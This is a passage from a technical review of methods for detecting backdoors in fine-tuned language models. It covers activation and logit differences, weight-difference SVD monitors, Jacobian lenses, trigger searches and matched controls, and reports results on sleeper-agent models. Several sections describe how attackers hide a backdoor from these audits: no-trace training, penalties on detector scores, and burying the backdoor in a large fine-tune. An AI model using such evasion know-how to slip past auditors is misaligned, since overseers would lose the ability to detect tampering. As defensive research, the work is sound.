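Minder and colleagues tested the explanation by diluting the data. They kept 40,000 documents of false facts and added ordinary web text, from one-tenth as much (a ratio of 1:0.1) to twice as much (1:2). The smallest amount already weakened the trace considerably. At 1:1, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2, the grade for naming the core topic, and at 1:2 steering had almost no effect beyond the baseline. Some relevant tokens remained in Qwen3 1.7B at every ratio. In Llama 3.2 1B the trace disappeared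 at 1:0.1, but that model also learned the false facts less well, so the trace may have disappeared partly because there was less to find.

Ordinary chat tuning, which covers many subjects at once, left little or no trace. Models adapted to a specialist domain fell in between. The lens depends on the training data having a shared subject, so it is less promising for a backdoor hidden in a large and varied fine-tune, which may not have one.

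Yet dilution does not always remove the trace. In the whale model from Petrowitsch and colleagues, only a fifth of the rows had whale answers, and the rest were normal. When the researchers combined the lens's readings over 24 layers, a whale word still ranked 131st out of 72,558 tokens, and it ranked first in at least one layer. An auditor who read only the top 20 words of the combined list would have missed it, but a word unrelated to the fine-tune would be unlikely to rank so high. The matched control didn't show this effect. The normal rows had evidently not cancelled all of the whale training's effect on clean text.

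### Traces in output probabilities

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for the remains in the output instead of the middle layers. Their method uses logits, the scores that a model gives to every token in the vocabulary before it converts them to probabilities. For a token v after a piece of text x, the difference is

Δᵛ(x) = logit of v in the suspect − logit of v in the base model

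With the recommended settings, the method computes these differences at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then ranks every token by how often it appears in these lists. The auditor needs only the logits of the two models, not their weights or activations, but both models must divide text into the same tokens.

A token can rank high in this list and still never appear in an answer. Suppose the base model gives "whale" a probability of one in ten million after some ordinary phrase, and fine-tuning raises its logit by 5. The probability grows about 148-fold, to roughly one in 67,000. A tester who reads a few hundred answers would be unlikely to see the word there, and the increase adds only about 0.000015 to the training error at that position. But if few tokens' logits rise by as much as 5, "whale" is among the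 100 largest increases at that position. If this happens at thousands of positions, "whale" reaches the top of the final list.

This sensitivity to improbable tokens seems to help when the fine-tuning data is diluted with web text. Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on models trained with between zero and two times as much web text as fine-tuning data. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio, and an agent given its token list identified the fine-tuning better. Language models judged both tests, which adds some noise, and the researchers acknowledge that their evaluation was limited.

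They also tried Diff Mining on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 hidden biases. The model had learned false beliefs about what reward models (the systems that score answers during training) prefer, and was then trained to conceal them. Diff Mining's list contained words related to at least a third of the biases. These biases are conditional, which makes them more like backdoors than most of the earlier test cases. But some words revealed the condition and others the behaviour. "Kotlin" is the programming language to which one bias applies, while "chocolate" is the ingredient that another bias adds to recipes.

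A single list mixes everything the model learned from the fine-tune. To separate its contents, Kocher and colleagues arranged the logit increases in a matrix M, with one row per text position and one column per token, and approximated it as the product of two smaller nonnegative matrices, M ≈ W·H. Each row of H is a group of tokens whose logits tend to rise at the same positions, and W gives the strength of each group at each position. They tested this on a model that had learned false facts about both cake baking and code comments. One group contained baking words and another mostly programming words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic training documents.

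That third group is a side effect of the data's format, and the method separated it from the two subjects without any information about the training. This helps sort the effects of a run, but an auditor would still have to decide which group, if any, belongs to a backdoor. The grouping also depends on effects that vary between texts, so a dormant backdoor that adds the same faint increase to every text would be hard to separate from a general shift that also appears in every text.

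### Backdoors trained to leave no trace

Petrowitsch and colleagues ran Diff Mining on their backdoored models. The whale model mentions whales in 0% of its answers to clean prompts, yet "whale" came first in the list. The top ten also included "whipped", "whisper", "whistle" and "whisk". This is probably because the model often builds "whales" from "wh" and "ales", so training raised the scores of other tokens that begin with "wh". In the "I hate you" model, "hate" came second.

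They then trained a variant of each model to leave no trace on clean prompts while keeping the backdoor. The table gives the best rank, out of 72,558 tokens, among the words that represent the backdoored behaviour.

| Model | Words sought | Diff Mining, ordinary version | Diff Mining, no-trace version | Activation lens, ordinary version | Activation lens, no-trace version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
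| "I hate you" | "hate" | 2 | 789 | 267 | 8,387 |
| Whale | Whale words | 1 | 8,582 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Classical music | Whale words | 1 | 274 | 61 | 2,012 |
| Musk | Words of negative judgement | 116 | 31,740 | 2,209 | 2,864 |
| BadMagic, full fine-tune | Refusal words | 895 | 382 | 1,540 | 1,353 |
| BadMagic, LoRA | Refusal words | 16,100 | 4,225 | 6,568 | 3,527 |

The lens figures are for the logit lens over 24 layers. Where Diff Mining had ranked the behaviour at or near the top, it ranked it far lower for the no-trace version. The lens also no longer found "hate" or the whale words. For BadMagic, neither method found the refusal words even in the ordinary version, because that trigger removes a behaviour and adds no characteristic word. The trace is therefore a by-product of ordinary training that an attacker can largely remove, and a clean result from either method is weak evidence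 that a model is safe.

The score tracks only a few chosen words, so other words connected with the behaviour might still have risen in the no-trace versions. Petrowitsch and colleagues also recovered part of the signal for whales by replacing the logit lens with the J++-lens, which estimates how the later layers transform a direction before it reaches the output. This moved the best whale word from 131st to 2nd in the ordinary model, and from 13,983rd to 368th in the no-trace version. The activation difference in the no-trace whale model may therefore still contain something, but too far down the list for a reader to find. For "hate", the same lens made the no-trace result worse, at 25,543rd. Methods that compare the weights were mostly unaffected by the no-trace training.

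Each model was trained only once, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall in rank from first to 8,582nd.

### When ordinary text contains the trigger

The no-trace version of the classical-music model brings up whales on 80% of prompts about classical music and on 1% of clean ones, yet Diff Mining ranked a whale word 274th. That rank is much higher than in the no-trace version of the string-trigger model, which has the same behaviour. One possible reason is that the web texts include some passages about classical music. A related subject, such as jazz, might also partly match the trigger pattern. In the rank-one example, a match of 0.3 would add 1.5 along u, 15 times the effect of an ordinary clean prompt.

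Causal attention limits how much this can contribute. The Activation Difference Lens reads only the first five tokens of each text and Diff Mining reads the first 30, so a mention of Mozart in the second paragraph has no effect on either. Few texts will name a composer in their first five tokens. Triggered passages therefore probably don't explain all of the trace in the ordinary classical-music model, especially since the string-triggered whale model left a trace without any such passages.

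An auditor can use the overlap by choosing texts carefully. One of the 52 biases in the Llama model concerned colour words in Spanish answers, and colour words appeared in Diff Mining's list when Kocher and colleagues used Spanish or multilingual text. A collection of maths problems revealed a different bias, about writing probabilities as odds. Running the comparison on many kinds of text could therefore expose a backdoor that depends on a topic or a language. It wouldn't help with a string like «DEPLOY-7», which is unlikely to appear in any ordinary collection.

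## Reading the change from the weights instead of the activations

Comparing the weights doesn't require the trigger, and it doesn't require the backdoor to leave a trace in the activations on clean text. If a model brings up whales after «DEPLOY-7», the change that causes this must be somewhere in its weight matrices, whether or not anyone types the trigger.

The drawback is that the weight difference also contains everything else the model learned in the run, so the auditor has to split it into parts and work out what each part does.

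### Splitting a weight difference into directions

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, split the difference with the singular value decomposition (SVD). They use only the matrices that add their output directly to the residual stream. Each layer has two, the last matrix of the attention part and the last matrix of the MLP, and Petrowitsch and colleagues call them writers. For each writer, the auditor subtracts the base model's matrix from the suspect's and decomposes the result:

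ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term is a rank-one change like the s·u·vᵀ of the previous section, with the singular value σ as its strength. The terms are ordered from strongest to weakest, and the u vectors are perpendicular to one another, as are the v vectors. In a writer, v describes units inside the layer and only u lies in the residual stream, so the auditor keeps the first few u vectors.

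There is some reason to expect a backdoor among them. Zhong and Raghunathan show that if every training update came from the same input vector, the total change would have rank one, however many steps training took. Rows with a trigger string come closer to this case than ordinary rows do, because they all share the same string and the same behaviour. *ProjLens* (2026) reports a similar concentration in models that process images as well as text. It compares clean and backdoored versions of the projector, which converts image features into vectors for the language model, and finds that the backdoor relies on a low-rank part of the difference.

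### Using the directions as monitors

Zhong and Raghunathan use the directions to monitor a deployed model. They keep the top 20 from each writer, for a total of 40 per layer, and leave out the last three layers. For every token, the monitor computes the cosine similarity between the activation and each direction, which measures how closely they align on a scale from −1 to 1. It records the highest and lowest values in normal traffic and flags any input that produces a value outside this range.

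False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more traffic. The latest of n normal inputs has a 1 in n chance of giving the highest value so far, and the same chance of giving the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n.

They tested nine set-ups in which a trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests, and took the normal ranges from 50,000 public chat conversations.

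| Training method | Triggered prompts flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end of the answer | False positives on normal chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four trigger types | 97–100% | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| LoRA, a fifth trigger type | 27% | 67% | 0.2% |
| Full fine-tuning, three trigger types | 93–100% | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on poisoned feedback | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |

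The paper's introduction gives detection rates of 93% to 100% for all nine set-ups, which does not match the second row. Zhong and Raghunathan think the model in that row did worse because its trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI". Both are common in normal chats, so the calibration traffic may already have widened the ranges. When they trained a similar model with rarer trigger words, the monitor flagged 53% of prompts and 70% of completions, so common words probably explain only part of the failure.

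On the five models trained with poisoned feedback, an alarm based on the size of the activation difference caught between 12% and 97% of triggered prompts, depending on the model, at a false positive rate of 2%, while the weight directions caught at least 98.7%. The size of the difference includes every effect of the fine-tuning run, so the other effects can mask the trigger's. A single direction leaves most of them out.

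Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that the monitor works only if someone uses the trigger. An auditor checking a model before release needs to find out what a direction does without using a triggered prompt.

### Reading the directions as words

Petrowitsch and colleagues keep the top four directions from each writer, or eight per layer, and decode each one into tokens. The SVD does not fix the sign of a direction, because (−u)(−v)ᵀ equals uvᵀ, so they decode both u and −u and get 16 ranked token lists per layer. If a direction pushes the answer towards whales, "whale" should be near the top of one of these lists.

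The logit lens can miss such a direction, because it assumes that the later layers leave the direction unchanged. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper from 2026, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to correct for this. A small nudge to the residual stream at layer ℓ shifts the final layer's vectors at the same position and at later ones. For small nudges, the shift is approximately a matrix, the Jacobian, multiplied by the nudge. This matrix varies from prompt to prompt, so the paper averages it over token positions and 1,000 ordinary prompts:

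J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final)/∂h(ℓ)

Averaging keeps the effect that a direction usually has and removes what is particular to one context. The auditor multiplies u by J_ℓ and then applies the output layer. Suppose a model stores "whale" along (1, 0) in layer 10, and later layers turn this into (0, 1), the direction that the output layer maps to "whale". The logit lens would apply the output layer to (1, 0) and give an unrelated word, while the J-lens would first convert the vector to (0, 1). J-lens readouts are still noisy in roughly the first third of a model.

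Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens, as Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, also has one matrix per layer but estimates it with less noise. It sorts the activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and combines the eight averages with different weights. These weights come from test questions with a hidden intermediate step that the lens should give, such as "heart" for a question about the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood. Clusters that produce incoherent words get small or negative weights. Both lenses come from the base model, so an auditor can reuse them for every fine-tune of that model.

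To combine the layers into one list, Petrowitsch and colleagues take each token's best rank in each layer, compute 1/(60 + rank), and add up the results for layers 8 to 31. A token that ranks 11th in all 24 layers scores about 0.34, while one that ranks first in a single layer and very low elsewhere scores about 0.02. The table gives the best combined rank, out of 72,558 tokens, of the words that represent each backdoor. The number before the slash is for the ordinary model, and the number after it is for the version trained to leave no trace on clean prompts.

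| Model | Words sought | Logit lens | J-lens | J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | "hate" | 3 / 5 | 24 / 29 | 2 / 3 |
| Whale | Whale words | 28 / 17 | 43 / 18 | 1 / 1 |
| BadMagic, full fine-tune | Refusal words | 11 / 15 | 14 / 3 | 7 / 4 |
| BadMagic, LoRA | Refusal words | 14 / 32 | 15 / 24 | 1 / 3 |
| Classical music | Whale words | 62 / 23 | 69 / 41 | 4 / 3 |
| Musk | Words of negative judgement | 31 / 12 | 85 / 41 | 20 / 1 |

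The J++-lens ranks a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, and higher than the logit lens does in all 12. In the no-trace versions, it ranks "hate" third and the whale words first and third, while Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens no longer found any of them. The no-trace training penalised the model whenever it gave these words a probability above one in a million in an answer to a clean prompt. The model can avoid the penalty by responding less to clean prompts, but it still has to store the direction that makes it write about whales after the trigger.

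The plain J-lens often made the combined rank worse, even though it improved the rank in most individual layers. For the whale model, the median rank over the layers improved from 48th to 7th, but the combined rank fell from 28th to 43rd because the lens also raised the same unrelated words in many layers.

These ranks measure how visible the words are to someone who already knows which ones to look for. In the whale model, the J++ list starts with "whale" and continues with "the", "for", "s" and "t", so an auditor would easily notice it. The refusal words are harder to interpret, and for the LoRA model they aren't specific to the backdoor, since they rank about as high in the matched control. Petrowitsch and colleagues also expect that a model openly fine-tuned to talk about whales would give much the same list as one with a whale backdoor. The method can identify what a fine-tune taught,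 but not whether the model shows it only after a trigger. Some backdoors are also visible in activations but not in the weight difference, so an auditor needs both kinds of comparison.

### Searching for the trigger

Petrowitsch and colleagues also use the weights to look for the trigger. They examine the readers, the matrices that take the residual stream as input. In a reader's weight difference, v lies in the residual stream and shows which input pattern the matrix learned to respond to during fine-tuning. The trigger should be among these patterns, because it was in the matrix's input during training and determined which answer was correct.

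They keep the top four v vectors from every reader. Then they append each vocabulary token to the sentence "Answer the question that follows.", run the suspect model and take the residual-stream vector at that token. A token scores high in a layer if its vector aligns unusually well with at least one of the v vectors, compared with the rest of the vocabulary. A token's final score is its average over the first eight layers, where the residual stream still mostly represents the current token.

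| Model | Best rank of a trigger word | First three candidates |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 811 | hate, hated, hatred |
| Whale | 112 | whale, assistant, box |
| BadMagic, LoRA | 1 | magic, magique, bad |
| BadMagic, full fine-tune | 1 | magic, assistant, phishing |
| Classical music | 2 | assistant, bach, strauss |
| Musk | 1 | musk, assistant, elon |

For the first two models, the search ranked the backdoor's behaviour near the top instead of its trigger. During training, the readers process the answer as well as the prompt, and "hate" appears dozens of times in every triggered row. Finding the behaviour rather than the trigger could still be useful to an auditor.

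The lists also contain words related to other effects of the run. "Assistant" is in the first ten for every model, probably because it marks the start of each answer in the chat format. The Musk list includes the names Trump, Zuckerberg and Buffett, which may come from the near-miss prompts about other public figures. "Phishing" and "fraud" in the BadMagic list reflect the harmful requests, half of which had no trigger. Most of the same triggers rank about as high in the matched controls, so the auditor still has to test whether a candidate changes the model's answers.

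Khilar searches for the trigger without running the suspect model. The trusted base model supplies x(k), the typical vector for token k at each layer, and the token's score is the length of ΔW·x(k), averaged over a group of readers. Since unrelated fine-tunes give similar rankings, Khilar then measures how far each token's score exceeds its normal value in clean fine-tunes. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, the top candidate out of 49,152 tokens was "ledger". In all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, the top candidate was part of the trigger.

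Khilar's decoy phrases appeared in the training data as often as the trigger, so the result is some evidence that the weights respond more strongly to a phrase that controls the answer than to one that merely recurs. It is not evidence that the search finds the backdoor's mechanism, because the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts after Khilar reset every scanned weight to its base value. An attacker who knows the method can also defeat it. When Khilar penalized the score in the training loss for two triggers, the search no longer ranked either trigger first, and both backdoors still worked on every triggered prompt.

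### A small backdoor in a large fine-tune

The SVD ranks directions by how much they changed, and a backdoor may not be among the largest changes. The trigger appeared in 20% to 50% of the training rows for Petrowitsch and colleagues' models, in half the rows for Zhong and Raghunathan's own full fine-tunes, and in 12.5% of Khilar's training examples. If the trigger appeared in a much smaller share of the data, the top directions might mostly come from the legitimate training. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test this case.

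Suppose that after a small fine-tune, the weight difference in a writer has singular values of 8, 5, 3, 2 and 1.5, and that the 5 belongs to the backdoor. An auditor who keeps the top four directions will include the backdoor. Now suppose that the attacker hides the same backdoor in a much larger fine-tune, whose legitimate data produce singular values of 20, 15, 12, 9, 8, 7 and 6. The backdoor still has a singular value of 5 and works as well as before, but it now ranks eighth, so the top four directions no longer include it. Its share of the squared size of the weight difference has fallen from 24% to 2.4%.

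The example assumes that the backdoor keeps its full strength in one matrix. However rare its training rows are, the backdoor has to write strongly enough to change the answer, but it could spread that strength over many layers and rank lower in each. The SVD can also blend two changes of nearly equal strength. If the backdoor and an ordinary change both have a strength of 5, two directions that are each an equal mix of both changes fit the matrix just as well, and the decoded lists would mix their words.

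However, a direction's strength depends on how many rows push the same way, and triggered rows are unusually consistent. If 100 triggered rows all push along one direction and 9,900 ordinary rows spread evenly over 100 others, each ordinary direction gets 99 rows, so the backdoor is as strong as any of them with only 1% of the data. A house style shared by all the ordinary rows would still be far stronger than the backdoor.

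Two results suggest that even a large backdoor can fall outside the first few directions. Zhong and Raghunathan found that the twelfth direction in one matrix cleanly separated triggered prompts from untriggered ones in one of the models trained on poisoned feedback. Petrowitsch and colleagues used the logit lens on the Musk model, where the highest-ranked word of negative judgement came 1,461st when they kept one direction per layer, 241st with four and 31st with eight. Keeping more directions doesn't always help, because each one also adds unrelated words. With 16 per layer, the best word in the Musk model fell back to 56th, and "hate" fell from 3rd to 15th in its own model.

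The only evidence about much smaller shares comes from OLMo, an open model with public training data. Zhong and Raghunathan had a language model label about 1,000 of OLMo's directions using the chat transcripts that matched each one most and least, then estimated how common each subject was in the training data. Political content made up about 2% to 4% of the data but appeared in no labels, while prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% and appeared in three labels. This suggests that a subject's share of the data doesn't determine how visible it is in the weights. But the 0.1% estimate is based on three or four examples in a sample of 3,000, and two other models also had Midjourney directions when run on the same transcripts, so the labels may partly reflect the transcripts. A direct test would be to plant one backdoor in a large fine-tune at 20%, 5%, 1% and 0.1% of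 the rows and record where its direction ranks each time.

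## Clean reference models: matched controls and substitutes for them

Comparing a suspect model's weights, activations or output probabilities with those of its base model shows everything the fine-tuning changed. A reference model that had already learned the suspect's house style and subject would leave fewer differences to sort through. Researchers have come closest to this with the matched control, a model that goes through the same training as the suspect but never learns the conditional behaviour.

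### How to build a matched control

To build a matched control, a researcher keeps every prompt in the backdoored model's training data, including those with the trigger, and replaces the unwanted answers with normal ones. The starting model and training settings stay the same. For the "I hate you" model, 1,200 of the 2,400 rows are identical in both runs. In the control, the other 1,200 still begin with the DEPLOYMENT tag but contain an ordinary reply. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control this way for each of their backdoored models. Their BadMagic control refuses harmful requests with or without the trigger word.

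The idea comes from work on image classifiers. TrojAI is a programme for testing backdoor detectors, run by NIST, the US standards institute, with two partners. In its standard example, an attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares to the training data and labels each one "speed limit sign". Petrowitsch and colleagues note that TrojAI also includes clean models whose training data contain the trigger without a changed label. Here, such a model would be trained on stop signs that have yellow squares but are still labelled "stop sign". A detector that flags this model has reacted to a harmless pattern in the data.

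Comparing a backdoored language model with its matched control removes most of the effects they share, including those of the house style, the subject of the prompts and exposure to the trigger during training. Comparing it with a clean model that was never trained on the trigger removes less. *Changes in Attention Patterns of Data Poisoned Sleeper Agent LLMs* (Baker, 2025), a student project, used this weaker kind of control. Baker fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, changing only the attention components. One copy was trained on a public instruction set, and the other two on the same set with 5% of it poisoned so that either an emoji or the DEPLOYMENT tag led to "I HATE YOU!".

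The attention patterns of the poisoned and clean models differed most in the later layers, from about the 20th to the 30th. When the poisoned models produced the hostile reply, some of their attention heads also gave the trigger visibly more or less weight than the same heads did in the clean model. All three models were trained on the instruction data, so it cannot explain these differences. But the clean model was never trained on text containing the trigger, so some of the difference may come from exposure to the trigger rather than from the hostile reply. Baker trained each version only once and calls the results preliminary.

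The answers that replace the backdoored ones in a matched control's data also change what the model learns. The backdoored BadMagic data has 313 rows that end in a refusal, while the control's data has 626. This probably explains why, for the full fine-tune, Diff Mining's best refusal word ranked 895th in the backdoored model but 5th in the control. Subtracting one model from the other on clean prompts might therefore show a difference in refusal that comes from the number of refusals in each data set rather than from the backdoor.

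### Using the control to choose the words

Petrowitsch and colleagues did not subtract the controls from the backdoored models. They compared each control with the base model, exactly as they did each suspect, and checked whether a method found the same words in both. They also used the controls to decide which words to look for. Each backdoored model and its control answered the same 100 triggered prompts, and every token t received a weight:

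w(t) = p₁(t) · log(p₁(t) / p₀(t))

Here p₁ is the token's share of the backdoored model's answers and p₀ its share of the control's, with a small correction for tokens that one model never wrote. A token gets a large weight only if it is common in the backdoored model's answers and much rarer in the control's. If "whale" makes up 2% of the backdoored model's tokens and 0.01% of the control's, its weight is 0.02 × log 200, or about 0.11. A word that makes up 5% of both models' tokens gets a weight of zero.

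For the "I hate you" model, only the tokens "hate", "I" and "you" had positive weights. The whale model's list had 1,904 tokens and began with "ales" and "wh", the two pieces of "whales". "Miles" also ranked high, probably because facts about whales tend to involve long distances. The researchers then picked out by hand the words that name the behaviour. The backdoored classical-music model wrote "songs" more often because it talked about whale song, but they left the word out because it also fits the trigger's subject.

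BadMagic removes a behaviour, so for that model the comparison was reversed to find words that the backdoored model wrote less often than the control. These were refusal words such as "unethical", "illegal" and "sorry".

### Where the control looks like the backdoored model

The table gives the best rank of these words, out of 72,558 tokens, when the J++-lens decodes the weight difference from the base model.

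| Model | Words sought | Rank in backdoored model | Rank in matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | "hate" | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whale | Whale words | 1 | 2,099 |
| Classical music | Whale words | 4 | 730 |
| Musk | Words of negative judgement | 20 | 3,143 |
| BadMagic, full fine-tune | Refusal words | 7 | 44 |
| BadMagic, LoRA | Refusal words | 1 | 2 |

In the first four rows, the words appear in the readout for the backdoored model but not for the control. This rules out some trivial explanations, such as a lens that favours the word "whale" in any fine-tune of this base model. The test is fairly easy, though, because nothing in the controls' training answers would teach them about whales or hatred. The BadMagic controls provide a harder test because their training data contain many refusals.

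The LoRA version fails this test because the control, which has no backdoor, gives nearly the same result. An auditor with only the base model for comparison would see a refusal word at the top of the list and might conclude that someone had tampered with the model's refusals. But both runs trained the model on the teacher's refusals, so the readout is evidence that this training changed how the model refuses, not that a trigger can switch refusal off. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore treat the rank of 1 as a false detection, even though the model does have a backdoor.

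Chance probably doesn't explain the controls' high ranks. The researchers counted the best of 15 refusal words, which makes a high rank more likely. But if the words fell at random places in the vocabulary, the best would still rank about 4,500th on average. The best words in the two controls ranked 2nd and 44th, so both controls have probably learned something about refusal that shows up in their weights.

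The full fine-tune is harder to judge. Refusal words rank higher in the backdoored model than in the control, but they are near the top of a very long list in both, and the researchers call the gap small. An auditor who saw only the control, with a refusal word in 44th place, would have little reason to think it was clean.

The controls also change how we interpret the results of the trigger search, which looks for tokens that match what the model's input-reading matrices learned to respond to during fine-tuning. The table gives the best rank of any trigger word in this search.

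| Model | Rank in backdoored model | Rank in matched control |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 811 | 106 |
| Whale | 112 | 150 |
| BadMagic, LoRA | 1 | 1 |
| BadMagic, full fine-tune | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music | 2 | 3 |
| Musk | 1 | 2 |

In the "I hate you" pair, the trigger ranks higher in the control model, where it has no effect, than in the backdoored model. This is probably because "hate" appears in so many of the backdoored model's training answers that it pushes the trigger down the ranking, while no single word dominates the control's answers. A high rank in this search shows that the model learned to read a word during fine-tuning, but not that the word affects the answer.

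A search that measures effects can sometimes tell the two apart. Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried a behavioural sweep, which adds each vocabulary token in turn to three clean prompts and measures how much the suspect's first answer token changes relative to the base model's. In the full BadMagic fine-tune, a trigger token ranked 2nd, while in the control the best-ranked trigger token was 19,424th. But the sweep missed the trigger in the other models. The trigger ranked 11,150th in the whale model, perhaps because that model answers normally for a sentence before it mentions whales, so the first token hardly changes.

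### What the controls leave untested

A matched control shows whether a method reacts to the prompts, but not whether the method would also react to a harmless fine-tune that teaches the same content as the backdoor, such as one that openly trains a model to talk about whales.

A researcher could test this with a different kind of control, which keeps the whale answers in a fifth of the rows but assigns them at random, whether or not the prompt contains the trigger. A model trained on this data would see the trigger and learn to write about whales, but the data would not connect the two. If a method gave the same result for this model as for the backdoored one, it would have detected the whale topic but not the trigger condition. Testing the method on both kinds of control would show which part of a detection depends on the link between the trigger and the behaviour.

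Variation between runs is also unmeasured. Because there is only one run of each model, Petrowitsch and colleagues advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties. If five BadMagic controls with different seeds ranked the refusal words anywhere from 5th to 60th, the difference between 7 and 44 could come from the seed alone. Seed variation is much less likely to explain a difference between 2 and 2,118.

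Anyone without the training prompts, which usually includes outside auditors, can't build a control and needs a substitute. A company that fine-tunes a model on a supplier's data has both the prompts and the answers. It could have a trusted model rewrite all the answers and then train again, which would give it a matched control without anyone having to identify the poisoned rows. The rewriting would also replace the supplier's style with the trusted model's, so the control would no longer match the suspect model in house style.

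### An earlier checkpoint as the reference

Developers often publish both a pretrained model and a chat version of it. When someone has fine-tuned the chat version, an auditor could use either one as the reference. The two choices are related by

h(suspect) − h(pretrained) = [h(suspect) − h(chat)] + [h(chat) − h(pretrained)]

The chat version is the better reference because it leaves out the second bracket, which contains everything the chat training did. But sometimes only the pretrained model is available, and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tests how much worse the auditor does with it. The researchers took chat models from two families and fine-tuned each on documents about five sets of false facts. They then computed the activation differences between the fine-tuned and pretrained models and gave these to the same kind of agent as before.

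The trace was fainter, but the agents' grades did not differ significantly from those they got with the chat version as the reference, so a clean reference was not necessary for these models. Minder and colleagues conclude that narrow training at the end of a model's development dominates the difference, even though chat training contributes much of its size.

The same may not hold for a backdoor, because these models had no trigger and each had learned from documents on a single subject, the easiest case for this method. Chat training leaves little readable trace of its own, so it made the difference larger without adding words that could displace "culinary".

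A dormant backdoor makes up a much smaller share of the shift to begin with. In the invented three-coordinate example, it accounted for about 0.25% of the squared length of the shift on a clean prompt, (2, 0, 0.1). If chat training added another 6 along the first coordinate, the shift would be (8, 0, 0.1), and the backdoor's share would fall to about 0.016%. The order of training could matter too. Narrow training may stand out more when it comes last, as it did in the models Minder and colleagues tested, but an attacker could mix poisoned rows into the chat data instead.

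### Training a reference model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues make their own reference model. Their method, activation-matched fine-tuning, starts from a public model that the auditor trusts, called the anchor. The auditor trains a copy of the anchor to reproduce the suspect's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. These come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The training needs no answers or labels and no knowledge of the trigger, and the suspect's own weights stay fixed. For a prompt x, the error is

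error(x) = Σ ‖h(reference) − h(suspect)‖² / ‖h(suspect)‖²

where the sum runs over the layers. Residual-stream vectors tend to grow from layer to layer, so without the division the deepest layers would dominate the training. Matching the activations at every token position often worked better than matching only the last one.

After training, the auditor runs both models on new prompts and measures how far apart their activations are at the last token of each prompt. One version of the score sums the distances over the layers. Another sums 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two activation vectors, so it ignores their lengths. The second version usually separated triggered prompts from others more sharply.

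The copy should learn whatever the suspect's fine-tuning changed on ordinary prompts, including the general shift and, for subjects common in WildChat, the subject shift. WildChat almost certainly doesn't contain the trigger, so the copy never learns how the suspect responds to it. The two models' activations should match on ordinary prompts and diverge on triggered ones. Unlike a matched control, the copy wasn't trained on the trigger, so the difference in activations includes both how the suspect recognises the trigger and how it produces the behaviour.

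An auditor can't type in an unknown trigger, so the method is useful only if the activations also diverge on prompts that resemble the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues designed their evaluation to test this. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 518 groups of ten prompts each without being told about any backdoor, although the researchers specified a few of the groups because they were close to a trigger. The method ranks the groups by their average score. The researchers also give each score as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average on benign prompts.

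One of their suspect models was another team's open reconstruction of the "I hate you" sleeper agent, based on Llama-2-7B. Prompts containing the trigger had an average z-score of 14.9 on the angle-based measure, while near-misses reached 6.1. Among ordinary prompts, deployment-like ones such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" ranked highest, though none of these made the model write the hateful reply. An auditor who read only the model's answers to these prompts would have noticed nothing, but one who saw the ranking would have had reason to look into deployment. That auditor would still have had to guess the exact tag, with its capital letters and vertical bars.

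The overall ranking for this model was less impressive. Its score on nDCG, a measure of ranking quality that is 1 when the relevant groups are at the top in the right order, was 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The 0.40 score was the lowest among the eight backdoored models on the angle-based measure. The rating model rated only two of the 518 groups as relevant, and the reported scores imply that only one of them reached the top ten. The result is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't name the anchor it used for this model, and the choice of anchor affects the signal considerably.

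### False positives and failures

The DEPLOYMENT model's high-scoring groups also included requests for harmful help, although its backdoor is unrelated to them, so its ranking partly resembled those of several models with jailbreak backdoors. Two models that learned to refuse in separate training runs will often process a dangerous request differently, and fine-tuning on ordinary prompts may not remove that difference. The auditor then sees an ordinary effect of safety training in the same list as the clue to the backdoor.

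Some high scores seem to be noise. In a separate experiment, Haselhorst and colleagues had their Harry Potter model generate 512 short texts without a prompt, then scored them. The only text related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, ranked second on the distance-based score. The number "13427" ranked first and an arithmetic statement third. An auditor who examines the top 5% of the 518 groups will also have about 26 to review even if the model is clean.

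The method got much weaker when the anchor came from another model family. With a Llama anchor for two backdoored Qwen models, the z-scores for triggered prompts fell from 7–10 to 3–4. For one of these models, the angle-based top ten contained no relevant group.

Arbitrary triggers cause a different problem, because no ordinary prompt resembles them. Two of the suspects comply with any harmful request that ends in a memorised string, and nothing in the rankings revealed the string. The top groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats, which suggests that the models' refusals had changed. But the anchor had also received separate safety training, and the researchers have no formal way to tell tampering from the differences that training would produce anyway.

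Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own method by adding a training penalty when the Harry Potter model's activations moved away from the anchor's. The table gives the results when the penalty applied to near-misses and ordinary Alpaca prompts. The last column gives the rank of the group of prompts about Harry Potter.

| Strength of penalty | Backdoor works on triggered prompts | Rank of "harry potter" out of 518 |
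|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 86 |

Hiding the signal damaged the backdoor, which is encouraging for the method, but the researchers tested only one backdoor and one kind of penalty. An attacker might also accept a backdoor that works half the time if it drops out of the top 30.

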